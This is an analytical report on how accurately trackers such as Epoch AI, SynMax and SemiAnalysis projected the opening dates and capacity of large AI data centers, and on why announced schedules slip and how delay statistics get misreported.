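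An early draft of SpaceX's IPO filing suggests how large the differences could be. It put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Morningstar calculates that, at this price, one month of Anthropic's payments, $1.25 billion, would more than cover SpaceX's investment in AI infrastructure.

That conclusion is almost certainly wrong, because the $2.7 million per MW can hardly include the chips. At that rate, 430 MW of server power would cost about $1.2 billion, or $5,300 for each of the 220,000 GPUs. By comparison, Google's order for 400,000 GB200s was worth about $15 billion, or $37,500 each.

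The fairer comparison is with the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI allows for construction. SpaceX built for less than a quarter of that, perhaps partly because the site already had a building. SpaceX deleted its figure from the later version, so it deserves some caution. If the figure is right and the servers cost the usual amount, Epoch AI's model overstates the total cost of those two clusters by about a third.

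## How opening dates are projected, and how Epoch AI's projections have fared

Epoch AI and SynMax both use the state of construction to estimate when a site's chips will start running. Epoch AI publishes one date for each phase of a site, with its reasoning, while SynMax gives its clients a range of dates. Epoch AI's earliest projections can now be checked. In November 2025 it predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW, and all five dates have passed.

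### From a finished roof to an opening date

Epoch AI estimates three dates for a large site. It dates the start of construction from the first satellite image or permit showing land clearing or building work, and the start of operation from the earliest sign that the site is drawing power or running computers. The third date is when total facility power reaches 1 GW, which can be long before the campus is complete.

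When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The date given for a site reaching 1 GW tends to be late, because permits and sharp images arrive only occasionally. By the time one shows that a site has passed 1 GW, the site may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

For many buildings Epoch AI uses a more specific rule:

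| Buildings | How Epoch AI chose the date | Projected opening |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 17–18 | Five months after the roof, plus four because the cooling units were unfinished | 19 October 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 2 | Gap between land clearing for the first and second buildings, plus company statements | 20 February 2027 |
| New Carlisle, 19–32 | The 22 months that earlier buildings took from a similar state | 17 March 2028 |
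| Shackelford County, 10 | Completion date in a Texas filing, plus six months | 11 November 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, 1–9 | The utility's date for two gas plants | 31 December 2028 |

The choice of rule can move a projected opening date by years. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that the first two roofs at the Louisiana site were complete by April 2026, so the 150-day rule would have those buildings running by mid-September. Epoch AI instead bases its date on the gas plants beside the campus, which the utility Entergy Louisiana expects by the end of 2028. The first building will probably open sooner. Epoch AI says only that all nine buildings will be running by the end of 2028, and Meta could bring in temporary turbines, as xAI did in Memphis.

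### SynMax's ranges

SynMax records when each project's land is cleared, its first structure goes up and its construction finishes. It projects an earliest, a median and a latest opening date for a new project, based on how long past projects took from first structure to opening.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due to open in 2025. They had about 9 GW of capacity in total, or 82% of what the country added that year by SynMax's count. The earliest and median build times were both five months shorter than in SynMax's older baselines.

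A range is more useful than a single date to anyone who has to plan for a late opening. But the article gives only the five-month improvement, not the build times, so outsiders can't apply or check the method. SynMax also excludes extreme delays and Meta's tents from its medians.

SynMax concludes that large projects no longer take longer than small ones. But the 138 projects in its study average only 65 MW, less than one Abilene building, so they are weak evidence of how long a 1 GW campus takes to build. A company's past record may not help much in predicting construction time either. Meta had the fastest project in the study, but its 11 projects were slower than average overall.

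### Where the clock starts and stops

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it would take between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to 1 GW. Its newsletter that month listed the headline "Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less" (Epoch AI, 2025). None of the sites had reached 1 GW, so these build times were partly forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

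By Epoch AI's later dates, Colossus 2 took about 1.3 years to reach 1 GW, New Carlisle 2.1 and Abilene 2.4. Colossus 2 was faster partly because xAI began with an existing building. Prometheus had still not reached 1 GW more than 4.6 years after land clearing began for its first two buildings in April 2022. Even if it had reached 1 GW in May 2026, as originally predicted, it would have taken about 4.1 years. Epoch AI must therefore have used a later start date for Prometheus, or left it out, when it gave a maximum of 3.6 years.

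The end of the period is just as hard to define. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it starts drawing power, and others when the first computing clusters come online. Crusoe announced at the end of September 2025 that Abilene's two-building first phase was live. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction to that announcement, the fastest time Cleanview had measured. Epoch AI's dates give almost 19 months for the same two buildings, because it starts from land clearing in May 2024 and doesn't count the second building until 24 December 2025.

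Developers also give "delivery" dates, which can be earlier still. Vantage promised the first building at Shackelford County for late 2026, but Epoch AI points out that this is when the tenant receives the building, not when the computers start running.

How accurate a forecast looks can depend on the definition of "operational". Epoch AI predicted in November 2025 that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be operational in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 16 April, the date in a post by Microsoft. But Microsoft (2026) says it brought equipment online and conducted "startup activities" in April, and it announced on 23 June that the building was fully operational. The opening was therefore two weeks later than forecast by the April date, or twelve weeks later by the June date. Microsoft says it finished ahead of schedule, which can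 also be true because its schedule was separate from Epoch AI's forecast.

### The five gigawatt predictions

The predictions of 4 November 2025 were for total facility power, but Epoch AI's site pages now give IT power. The table converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by Epoch AI's default peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the other two sites. For example, New Carlisle's 626 MW of IT power at the end of January becomes 626 × 1.2 = 751 MW of facility power.

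| Site and peak PUE | Predicted month for 1 GW | Facility power at the end of that month | When later data reach 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (1.2) | January 2026 | 751 MW | 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (1.4) | February 2026 | 335 MW | 15 June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, now Fairwater Atlanta (1.2) | March 2026 | 385 MW | Not reached; complete at 763 MW |
| Prometheus (1.2) | May 2026 | 442 MW | Projected for July 2027 |
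| Abilene (1.4) | July 2026 | 577 MW | 1 November 2026 (estimate) |

Epoch AI was too optimistic about all five. At the end of their predicted months, the sites had a combined 2.5 GW, half of the 5 GW predicted. The three that reached 1 GW did so 7 weeks (New Carlisle), 13 weeks (Abilene) and 15 weeks (Colossus 2) after the predicted month ended. These delays are fairly small compared with build times of one to two and a half years, but larger relative to the time remaining. In November 2025, New Carlisle was about three months from its predicted date but took four and a half, and Colossus 2 took nearly twice as long as predicted.

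The delay at New Carlisle was real. According to Epoch AI, an image from 9 February 2026 showed unfinished generators at five buildings that the site needed to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI's date of 23 March for reaching 1 GW is less certain, because it was inferred from how long similar buildings had taken. If the site's peak PUE is below 1.10, its 910 MW of IT power in March amounted to less than 1 GW in total, and it would have passed 1 GW only with the next two buildings in October.

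**Colossus 2.** The evidence for a delay is strongest here, since SpaceX's filing and the satellite images both show how little was running in January. Epoch AI moved its forecast for when the site would reach a gigawatt to May, in a 19 January post that 3DTested quotes. Epoch AI's later figures put facility power at about 690 MW on 6 April and 1,320 MW on 15 June, so the new date was either right or a few weeks early. It was also far more accurate than Musk's claim, two days before the post, that the site already had a gigawatt.

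Epoch AI got both the date and the size wrong for Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes the roof of Building 4 as almost complete on 14 October 2025. Adding 150 days gives 13 March 2026, the opening date Epoch AI predicted. In mid-May equipment was still strewn around the building, and Epoch AI now dates its opening to 14 June, three months later than predicted.

The site was still below 1 GW after the building was finished. It has 636 MW of IT power, so it would need a peak PUE (the ratio of total power to IT power) of 1.57 to reach 1 GW. Even a peak PUE of 1.4, which may suit a site built by the colocation company QTS, gives only 890 MW. Epoch AI had called the site "borderline 1 GW" in November, so it must have lowered its estimate since. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

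At the end of May 2026, Prometheus was about 560 MW short of 1 GW. Part of the gap came from a correction in April, when Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate, lowering the site's final capacity by very roughly 200 MW of facility power. Most of the gap was a delay, as the remaining tents did not yet have their gas plants. Epoch AI now expects the site to have enough buildings for 1 GW by 14 July 2027, or by 15 January 2027 if the peak PUE is 1.4.

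### The Abilene revisions

Abilene is the best-documented case of Epoch AI revising its estimates. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were operational, with 0.6 GW of total facility power, and that it expected the campus to be complete in the third quarter. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was in operation, which implied that only two buildings were running.

In response, Epoch AI moved its date for reaching 600 MW from 1 April to late May. It also reassessed Buildings 7 and 8 and moved their dates from July to November. This delayed the 1 GW date too, because the site needs at least seven buildings to reach 1 GW.

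The new May date was a compromise between how the buildings looked from above and what Oracle had posted. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete on 24 March, though with fewer parked cars than the first two, but Oracle implied in its post that they weren't running on 22 April. Epoch AI allowed another month after the post, and noted that this would give them the same 16 months from land clearing to operation as Building 1.

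The next firm evidence came on 10 September, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings. The June copy of Epoch AI's dataset showed four buildings in May and no more until 1 November, when the total rose to eight. This time, the projected date for Buildings 5 and 6 was at least seven weeks too late.

The opening dates for Buildings 7 and 8 are still projected by analogy. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed Building 3 had opened seven months later, in April, so it added seven months to March for Building 8. But it has since revised Building 3's opening to 23 May, almost eight months after the September image. The same reasoning would now put Building 8's opening at about 18 November instead of 1 November, so the last row of the gigawatt table is the least reliable.

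### Why the dates ran late in the same direction

One likely cause is the 150-day rule. Epoch AI's pages for four sites give both a roof date and a later opening date that doesn't simply come from the rule:

| Building | Roof complete or nearly so | Epoch AI's date for operation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, 11 | 10 May 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 227 days |
| Prometheus, 5 | 1 June 2025 | 18 January 2026 | 231 days |
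| New Carlisle, 16 | 26 September 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 178 days |
| Abilene, 4 | 26 September 2025 | 23 May 2026 | 239 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta, 4 | 14 October 2025 | 14 June 2026 | 243 days |

All five took longer than 150 days, and the median was 231 days, or about seven and a half months. The individual figures are rough because crews may have finished a roof weeks before the image that shows it, and a building may have been running for weeks before Epoch AI noticed. Still, an allowance that is about 80 days too short would explain much of the 7-to-15-week slip in the gigawatt dates.

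Epoch AI seems to have moved in this direction. It added four months to the usual five for Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle, and at Shackelford County it allows six months after the construction completion date in a permit. Neither change would have helped much at Colossus 2, where Epoch AI had relied on xAI's schedule, or at Hyperion, where the buildings are ahead of the power plants.

This is consistent with SynMax's finding that build times have fallen, because developers can build faster than they used to and still open later than a tracker projected.

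### The other predictions from November 2025

Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, the most of any site. That figure probably came from xAI's plan for 550,000 Blackwell GPUs, which at 2.53 H100e each would be 1.39 million. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the site had 1.11 million, 21% less than predicted.

At that point, the forecast would have counted as a miss. On 27 November, Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.475 million, 5% more than predicted, after increasing its estimate of the site's B300 chips from 330,000 to about 475,000. On current figures, the forecast came true a month early. Epoch AI logged the change under "Revisions", not "Buildout progress", and didn't say when the extra chips started running.

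Epoch AI predicted that Fairwater Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027. By May 2026, however, Microsoft had replaced the ground preparation for its original design with a layout for nine new buildings. Epoch AI assumes these will take two years from that point, so it now expects completion in May 2028, eight months later than it had predicted. A forecaster could hardly have foreseen the redesign by looking at roofs and chillers, so this miss is weak evidence of how well the method works for buildings already under construction.

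In its September copy, Epoch AI still projected that Hyperion's first phase would open in January 2028, with 1,676 MW of IT power. The November page lists 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 and the rest a year later. It is too early to tell whether the new projection is more accurate.

### Judging old projections by new data

A fair test needs copies of the dataset from particular dates, because Epoch AI revises its record of the past as well as its forecasts. Prometheus is the clearest example. The June copy listed it as the largest site in the world on 28 May 2026, with 760,000 H100e. At the ratio of chips to power now listed for the site, that would be about 670 MW of IT power, or 800 to 935 MW of facility power. Someone who scored the May prediction in June would have recorded a near miss.

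The September copy lists 493 MW of IT power at the site in mid-May, but the October page lists 368 MW for the same day. Epoch AI corrected its earlier figures because infrared video from August showed only four of the six southern tents running, although the tents had looked structurally complete in May. The forecast for 30 October also fell, from 785 MW in the September copy to 471 MW on the October page.

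The June and September copies also allow a broader comparison. The June copy schedules capacity increases at 20 sites between 21 June and the end of 2026. By September, 14 of them had kept the same date to within a few days. Two had moved earlier, Google's New Albany site by four months and Colossus 2 by two weeks. Four had moved later:

- New Carlisle's next two buildings slipped by four months.
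- The first two phases at Goodnight both slipped by exactly six months, which looks more like a new allowance for fitting out than something seen in an image.
- Amazon's site in Madison County slipped by more than five months.
- Prometheus slipped too, and Epoch AI has since postponed it again.

Not all of the 14 unchanged dates can be counted as successes. Some were still in the future in September, and a date can stay the same only because nobody has bought a new satellite image.

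Epoch AI generates its automatic log from its dataset, so an entry under "Buildout progress" may mean only that a projected date has arrived. This makes it harder to check the projections against what happened. On 1 December 2026, the log recorded that Google's Fort Wayne site and Stargate UAE, OpenAI's site in the Emirates, had become operational and that Google's Red Oak site had doubled its power. The June copy of the dataset had scheduled all three changes for that day. Three sites on two continents are very unlikely to have all made these changes on a date chosen six months earlier. The same probably applies to Prometheus, for which the log added about 200 MW on 30 November, the date projected in early October.

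Counting such entries as outcomes would mark every projection that Epoch AI left unchanged as correct. Not all of its projections would be marked correct, though. In both the June and September copies, Epoch AI projected that a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would open on 15 November. The June copy listed it at 990,000 H100e, enough to rank third in the world. The site was not among the five largest that Epoch AI listed on 30 November, so Epoch AI must have postponed the opening or reduced the estimate before then.

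The best evidence about outcomes comes from outside the dataset, in Oracle's statements about Abilene, SpaceX's filing and Microsoft's announcements, but these cover only a few of the sites. For New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta, Epoch AI both made the forecast and estimated the result, partly with the same rules of thumb.

Five predictions are also too few to measure a typical error. If each date had been equally likely to be too early or too late, and the errors were independent, all five would have been too early about 3% of the time. But the errors weren't independent, since several of the dates probably relied on the same 150-day rule. Epoch AI also didn't publish a probability or range with the dates. A seven-week miss would be unremarkable for a forecast that allowed three months either way, but a serious failure for one that allowed two weeks.

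In the six months before its article on supposedly cancelled data centers, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for hyperscalers' self-built North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its colocation forecast by less than 5%. These small changes show that the forecasts were stable, but don't show whether they were accurate. A total can also hold steady while delays at some sites offset faster progress at others, so a stable total doesn't mean that any particular site is on schedule.

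## How often announced opening dates are met

Epoch AI's projections cover a few dozen very large sites. Measuring how often developers across the industry meet their announced dates requires an earlier list of those dates and a record of what opened afterwards. A monthly US government survey provides both for power plants. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* notes that data centers have no equivalent, so the figures come from firms that sell data or investment research, and most are forecasts made before the announced dates had passed.

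### SynMax's back-check

SynMax has published one of the few comparisons of planned opening dates with actual openings. It selected the 168 American projects that were due to open by 30 June 2026, according to its partner IIR Energy's project list as of 8 September 2025. Of their combined 11 GW of capacity, about 5.5 GW opened on time.

These dates were less than ten months away, so developers were missing near-term targets as well as distant ones. Yet about 10 GW opened by the end of June, almost as much as the list had shown for that period, because roughly 5.3 GW came from projects that IIR added after September. Sightline Climate estimates that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, so most of the added projects were probably already under way in September but missing from the list.

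SynMax's *Beyond the Hype* reports that IIR's project list grew by more than 50 GW between late June and the autumn of 2025, to over 160 GW. The September list overstated total capacity by only about 10%, but it was wrong about half of the capacity it included.

The back-check was mainly meant to test SynMax's ranges of opening dates. If those ranges are reliable, developers should nearly always miss an announced date that falls before the earliest date in SynMax's range.

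| Developer's date | Projects | Capacity | Projects that slipped | Share of capacity that slipped | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 11 | 99% | 282 days |
| Between SynMax's earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 31 | 79% | 106 days |
| Before SynMax's median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66 | 69% | 192 days |

Twelve projects had announced opening dates earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate. Eleven of them slipped, and SynMax calls these "successfully identified". The only one to open on schedule was a 30 MW facility. If each project had an even chance of slipping, at least 11 of 12 would slip only about 0.3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, these delays were also the easiest to predict.

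The result for the median date is harder to interpret. SynMax writes that accuracy there "lands near 50%, exactly as probability theory predicts", but its table gives 66% of projects and 69% of capacity. A good forecast should produce figures above 50%, because a project has an even chance of opening by its median date, so a developer who promises an earlier date should miss it more than half the time. SynMax doesn't publish how many projects opened before its median date, which would test the forecast directly.

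The groups don't add up either. Any date before the median must fall either before the earliest date or between the earliest date and the median, so there should be 51 such projects, not 100. SynMax labels all three groups "within 90 days" without explaining what this means. It may have included dates up to 90 days after the median, which would explain the extra projects. Or it may have counted a project as late only after 90 days, in which case developers missed more dates than the table shows. Some tolerance is reasonable, because vendors such as IIR usually report the quarter a project opens in, not the day.

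The table omits the remaining 68 projects, with 3.5 GW, which would show how often SynMax fails to predict a delay. The published totals allow a rough estimate. If 5.5 GW of the 11 GW opened on time, the other 5.5 GW was late. The 100 projects dated before the median account for 5.2 GW of that, which leaves 0.3 GW late among the 68 projects, or about 9% of their capacity.

However, the totals conflict. If 10 GW opened and 5.3 GW of it was not on the list, only 4.7 GW could have come from the list, not 5.5 GW. Using 4.7 GW raises the late share among the 68 projects to about 31%. Both shares are well below 69%, so SynMax's forecasts probably helped distinguish late projects from on-time ones.

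The recorded opening dates also contain errors, because SynMax took them from vendors and not from its images. SynMax's *Drone imagery confirms Helios 1 DC01 operational* shows how late such dates can be. The developer Galaxy opened the building in early July 2026, and SynMax drone images showed it running on 31 July, but the vendor IIR still listed a start date of 30 November. Using that date would place the opening almost five months too late. SynMax's own estimate of early October was also too late.

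SynMax sells the product it tested, and it chose the test's starting date, tolerance and groups. Only SynMax's clients can repeat the test. Its claim that satellite observations outperform permits and insiders' estimates goes beyond the evidence, because the company compared its forecasts only with the dates on IIR's list.

### Forecasts of delay for 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of American data center projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The figure came from SynMax, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026). It is a share of projects, not megawatts, and more than eight months of the year remained when the article appeared.

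Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a cross-check against permits, public statements and interviews. The Financial Times presumably did this check, because SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says that SynMax's own analysis used only observation. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy told the newspaper that their projects were on schedule.

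A project can miss its first announced opening date but still meet a revised one. SynMax calls delays "a moving target" because companies announce dates years ahead and then quietly change them, and it now records both the original and the current date. Delay figures are hard to compare unless their sources state which date they used.

In February, Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open that year. The estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) explains the reasoning. Of the 16 GW due, 11 GW had not visibly progressed beyond an announcement. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed, and developers of another 10% of projects postponed them with little notice. Wang writes that, given that record, delays to 30 to 50% of capacity "wouldn't be surprising".

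Sightline's estimate is hard to reconcile with its own figures. It implies that 8 to 11 GW, or 50 to 70% of the 16 GW, would open in 2026. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 GW would have to go from announcement to operation in ten months, well under the construction time Sightline gives as typical. If only the 5 GW opened, the shortfall would be about 70%. The smaller shortfall it forecast would make sense if more capacity was under construction than Sightline had recorded.

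Uptime Institute's *Many giant data center projects advance, despite risks* (2025) covers a longer period, with proposals since 2021 for data centers above 100 MW. Many had advanced quickly, but "a similar number" had progressed little or stalled. AInauten's *Stymied datacentre projects threaten global AI revolution* gives the total as 250 projects and reports that Uptime expects roughly half to be cancelled or delayed. That is a stronger claim than the one in Uptime's December article, since a stalled project may resume. Neither article measures how many projects met an announced date.

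In mid-2026, The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies had found only 12 GW of the 24 GW due in the United States that year under construction. The research firm GlobalData grouped projects by the year they were announced. In MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), its analysts report that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 (90%) had not reached construction by June 2026, and they rated only 31 of the 526 as highly likely to do so. The same article says that an AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so most projects announced in 2025 would not be expected to have started construction by then. The 149 projects announced in 2023 that had not started are more worrying, though the article doesn't say how many were announced that year.

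| Source | What the figure covers | Result | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax, back-check | US capacity listed in September 2025 as due by June 2026 | About 50% opened on time | Outcome |
| Delfineo, citing the Financial Times | US projects due in 2026 | Nearly 40% at risk of being over three months late | Forecast |
| Wang | World capacity due in 2026, sites above 50 MW | 30–50% likely to miss the year | Forecast |
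| The Register, citing Jefferies | US capacity due in 2026 | 50% not under construction | Status in mid-2026 |
| Uptime Institute | Proposals above 100 MW since 2021 | About as many stalled or slow as advancing | Status in late 2025 |
| MEED, citing GlobalData | Projects announced in 2025 | 90% not in construction | Status in June 2026 |

Several of these results are close to half, but they are halves of different things, so they don't confirm one another.

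### How delays became cancellations

Sightline's figure changed as other outlets repeated it. On the day Sightline released it, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's data centers would be late "or may never be built at all". According to Futurism's *Cancel Culture*, Bloomberg then used a US version of the data, with 12 GW due in 2026 and only a third of it under construction. TechSpot applied the global 30 to 50% estimate to the United States, described the projects as "delayed or canceled", and gave the capacity without visible progress as 16 GW instead of 11 GW.

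By October, the headline of KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) described "nearly half of all planned projects" as delayed or cancelled, without limiting the claim to projects due in 2026. Sightline's database had only nine cancelled projects, and Axios noted that most of the troubled projects were delayed rather than cancelled. Sightline contributed to the confusion because its own headline said that half of the pipeline "may not materialize".

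### SemiAnalysis's objection

In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disputed the headline. They argued that Sightline's list misses much of the real construction, since the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than the 5 GW it reported. They also argued that the list is full of speculative projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis's model places such projects in 2028 or later, so it doesn't count them as delayed if they don't open in 2026.

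The evidence that trackers miss some construction is fairly strong. SynMax checked back and found that about half of the capacity that opened had not been on IIR's list nine months earlier, and Sightline's list could easily have similar gaps. Sightline's forecast also makes more sense if its construction figure was too low.

Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree mostly about what to call speculative projects. Both think much of the capacity without any visible construction will not open in 2026. Sightline counts it as late because developers gave 2026 as the date, while SemiAnalysis says nobody should have believed the date. A utility deciding which promises to plan for needs to know how often developers miss their dates, including the unrealistic ones. A list that leaves out speculative projects is more useful to an investor estimating how many chips will be running by December.

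Knuhtsen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the sources behind the headline take announcements at face value, because Sightline concluded that many announced dates were wrong. The accusation that Sightline's database is "vibe-coded" also lacks published evidence. Wang describes an "AI engine" that collects data and analysts who add context, but this description doesn't show how carefully anyone checks individual projects.

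Sightline does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. Its founders have since announced in CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that the company is now called Currence. On 27 July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported Currence's figures, which were the same as in February, including the 5 GW under construction. At least that number should have changed after five months of building, so the figures appear to repeat the old outlook and don't provide new evidence for it.

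### What goes into the denominator

A made-up example shows how one year's results can support opposite headlines. Suppose developers have announced that 30 GW will open during the year. At the start of the year, 14 GW is under construction, including 8 GW that belongs to hyperscalers, and work on the other 16 GW hasn't begun. By December, the hyperscalers have opened 7.5 GW and the other builders 3.5 GW, for a total of 11 GW.

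| Denominator | Share opened on time | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Everything announced | 11 ÷ 30 = 37% | Nearly two-thirds of data center capacity misses its date |
| Projects under construction | 11 ÷ 14 = 79% | Most data centers open on time |
| Hyperscaler projects under construction | 7.5 ÷ 8 = 94% | Big Tech's building program is on schedule |

All three headlines would be accurate, but none would give the total capacity that opened if the list left out some projects. Another 5 GW from unlisted projects would raise the total from 11 GW to 16 GW, more than the 14 GW that the list showed under construction.

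According to SynMax, developers originally announced 2026 openings for nearly 600 American projects totaling more than 30 GW. By April, SynMax considered only about 200 of them, totaling about 10 GW, likely to open that year. It doesn't say how many of the other 400 were cancelled and how many were delayed. The average project was about 50 MW in both the original and the remaining group, so these totals don't suggest that larger projects were more likely to be cancelled or delayed.

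The share of capacity that opens on time also depends on when the list of planned openings was compiled. In January, SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* gave the target for 2026 as 22.6 GW, down from the original 30 GW. By the summer, IIR's list showed 21 GW. If 15 GW opens in 2026, developers will have delivered 50% of the original total, 66% of the January target or 71% of the summer list. Developers can therefore improve their apparent record just by moving projects to 2027 before anyone makes the comparison.

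### Requests to connect to the grid

Connection requests are an even looser measure of future capacity than announcements. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large electricity users, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That is nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW.

Data centers accounted for over 87% of the requests, or about 357 GW. Using a private method, SemiAnalysis classifies 311 GW of this as "phantom" demand, which would leave roughly 46 GW of more credible projects. That would still be more than half of the record peak.

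One reason for the excess is that developers can request power at several sites before choosing one. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) notes that some Texas applicants are considering multiple sites. Adding up their requests counts the same data center more than once. The 35% in the title is the share of announced U.S. capacity that may be built, not the share that will open on time.

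A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to document their control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept terms for reducing their power use. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative applications began to slow after that. The minimum fee is tiny compared with the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of IT power, so the site requirement was probably the greater obstacle. The national queue has still grown, from over 500 GW in December 2025 to more than 1,000 GW by June 2026.

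Rejected requests can also inflate cancellation statistics. If a developer applies at four sites and builds at one, a count of applications will include three failures, even if the data center opened on schedule.

### How much will open in 2026

SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers* predicts 14 to 16 GW for the United States, compared with the 21 GW it says SemiAnalysis forecast. About 2 GW of the 21 GW was planned for sites where land had not been cleared, and several more gigawatts would have to be finished earlier than SynMax's median projected dates. The full-year total won't be known until 2027.

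SynMax says the 21 GW figure can be right only if its own data is missing projects, and it sees no evidence that it is. But its back-check is evidence that such gaps can be large. The list for 2026 should be more complete by now, because IIR has had longer to find projects, but unlisted openings could still offset some of the delays.

The recent pace of openings fits SynMax's forecast better than SemiAnalysis's. If SynMax's figure of 10 GW covers the ten months to the end of June, developers were opening about 1 GW a month, which would put the first half of 2026 at 6 GW. To meet SynMax's forecast, they would then have to open 8 to 10 GW in the second half. SemiAnalysis's forecast would require 15 GW, or two and a half times the earlier pace. A late surge is possible, since many projects have year-end dates.

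SynMax also says it has made the same prediction "consistently since January", but its other articles don't fully support this. In January it expected the 2026 total to fall at least 4 GW short of the 22.6 GW target, which allows any total up to 18.6 GW. In April it put the likely total at around 10 GW, well below its later range.

SemiAnalysis's forecasts have been steadier, but if 15 GW opens, a forecast that stayed at 21 GW will have been 40% too high all year. Knuhtsen and colleagues also list as a success their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. The year was not over in June, so the prediction could be checked only against CoreWeave's own guidance, which it matched.

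Analysts still disagree about how much data center capacity opened in 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW. Jefferies counted 8.9 GW, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*, and SynMax puts additions in the United States alone at about 11 GW. Differences in minimum size and in the definition of "operational" probably explain part of the gap. Even a final count may not settle whether a forecast was right, because forecasters could choose whichever total best fits their prediction.

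For 2027, the trackers mostly report how little work has started. In January, SynMax had seen no land clearing for 79% of what was due in 2027. By April, more than 60% of the 2027 projects had yet to begin construction, according to Delfineo. A small building doesn't need an early start, but SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reports that half of the projects originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead. In June 2026, about 18 months before the last quarter of 2027, SynMax reported that land had not been cleared for much of the capacity due that quarter.

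## Why announced schedules slip, and which announcements are more reliable

Data centers open late for ordinary reasons, such as slow permits, late equipment and a shortage of electricians. But developers also have reasons to publish dates they are unlikely to meet. Announcing a date is easy, and missing it rarely brings a penalty unless the developer has put it in a contract or given it to shareholders.

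### Why developers announce early

An early date can help a developer find a tenant. In June 2025 the power company APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase "slated for early 2026". The company was still looking for data center developers, hyperscalers and AI companies to join the project. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis have found no news of the campus since.

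Developers also need money, and an early opening date makes a project more attractive to investors because they can expect revenue sooner. GlobalData's analysts write in MEED that large technology companies promoted projects of unprecedented size in 2025 to raise capital.

Competition for electricity is another reason to announce projects early. A grid connection takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Developers and landowners therefore often announce a project based on a preliminary estimate of the available power, before they have financing, engineering studies or equipment orders.

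Some announcements seem to produce little except publicity. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no construction in satellite images and little on the company's website apart from a contact button.

Analysts mostly infer these motives from what developers do. Some developers may believe the dates they announce, especially if they have never built a data center. First-time developers are building almost half of the planned US capacity, according to a Bloomberg column summarised in The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026).

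### Phrases with more than one meaning

"Broken ground" can mean that crews have only disturbed the soil, as at Ajman. Cloudburst broke ground in San Marcos in November 2025 for a 50 MW first phase, then due by the end of 2026. Seven months later it had not started building the shell.

News reports can easily present the date for a "first phase" as the date for the whole campus. Vantage promised only the first of ten buildings at Shackelford County for late 2026, but Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* described the project as having an "anticipated 2026 completion date". Epoch AI expects the tenth building to open in November 2028, almost two years later than a reader of that article could assume.

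A claim of "up to 5 GW" sets a maximum but no minimum. The developer of Data City, which is advertised at 5 GW, could build only the first 300 MW (6%), or nothing, without contradicting such a claim.

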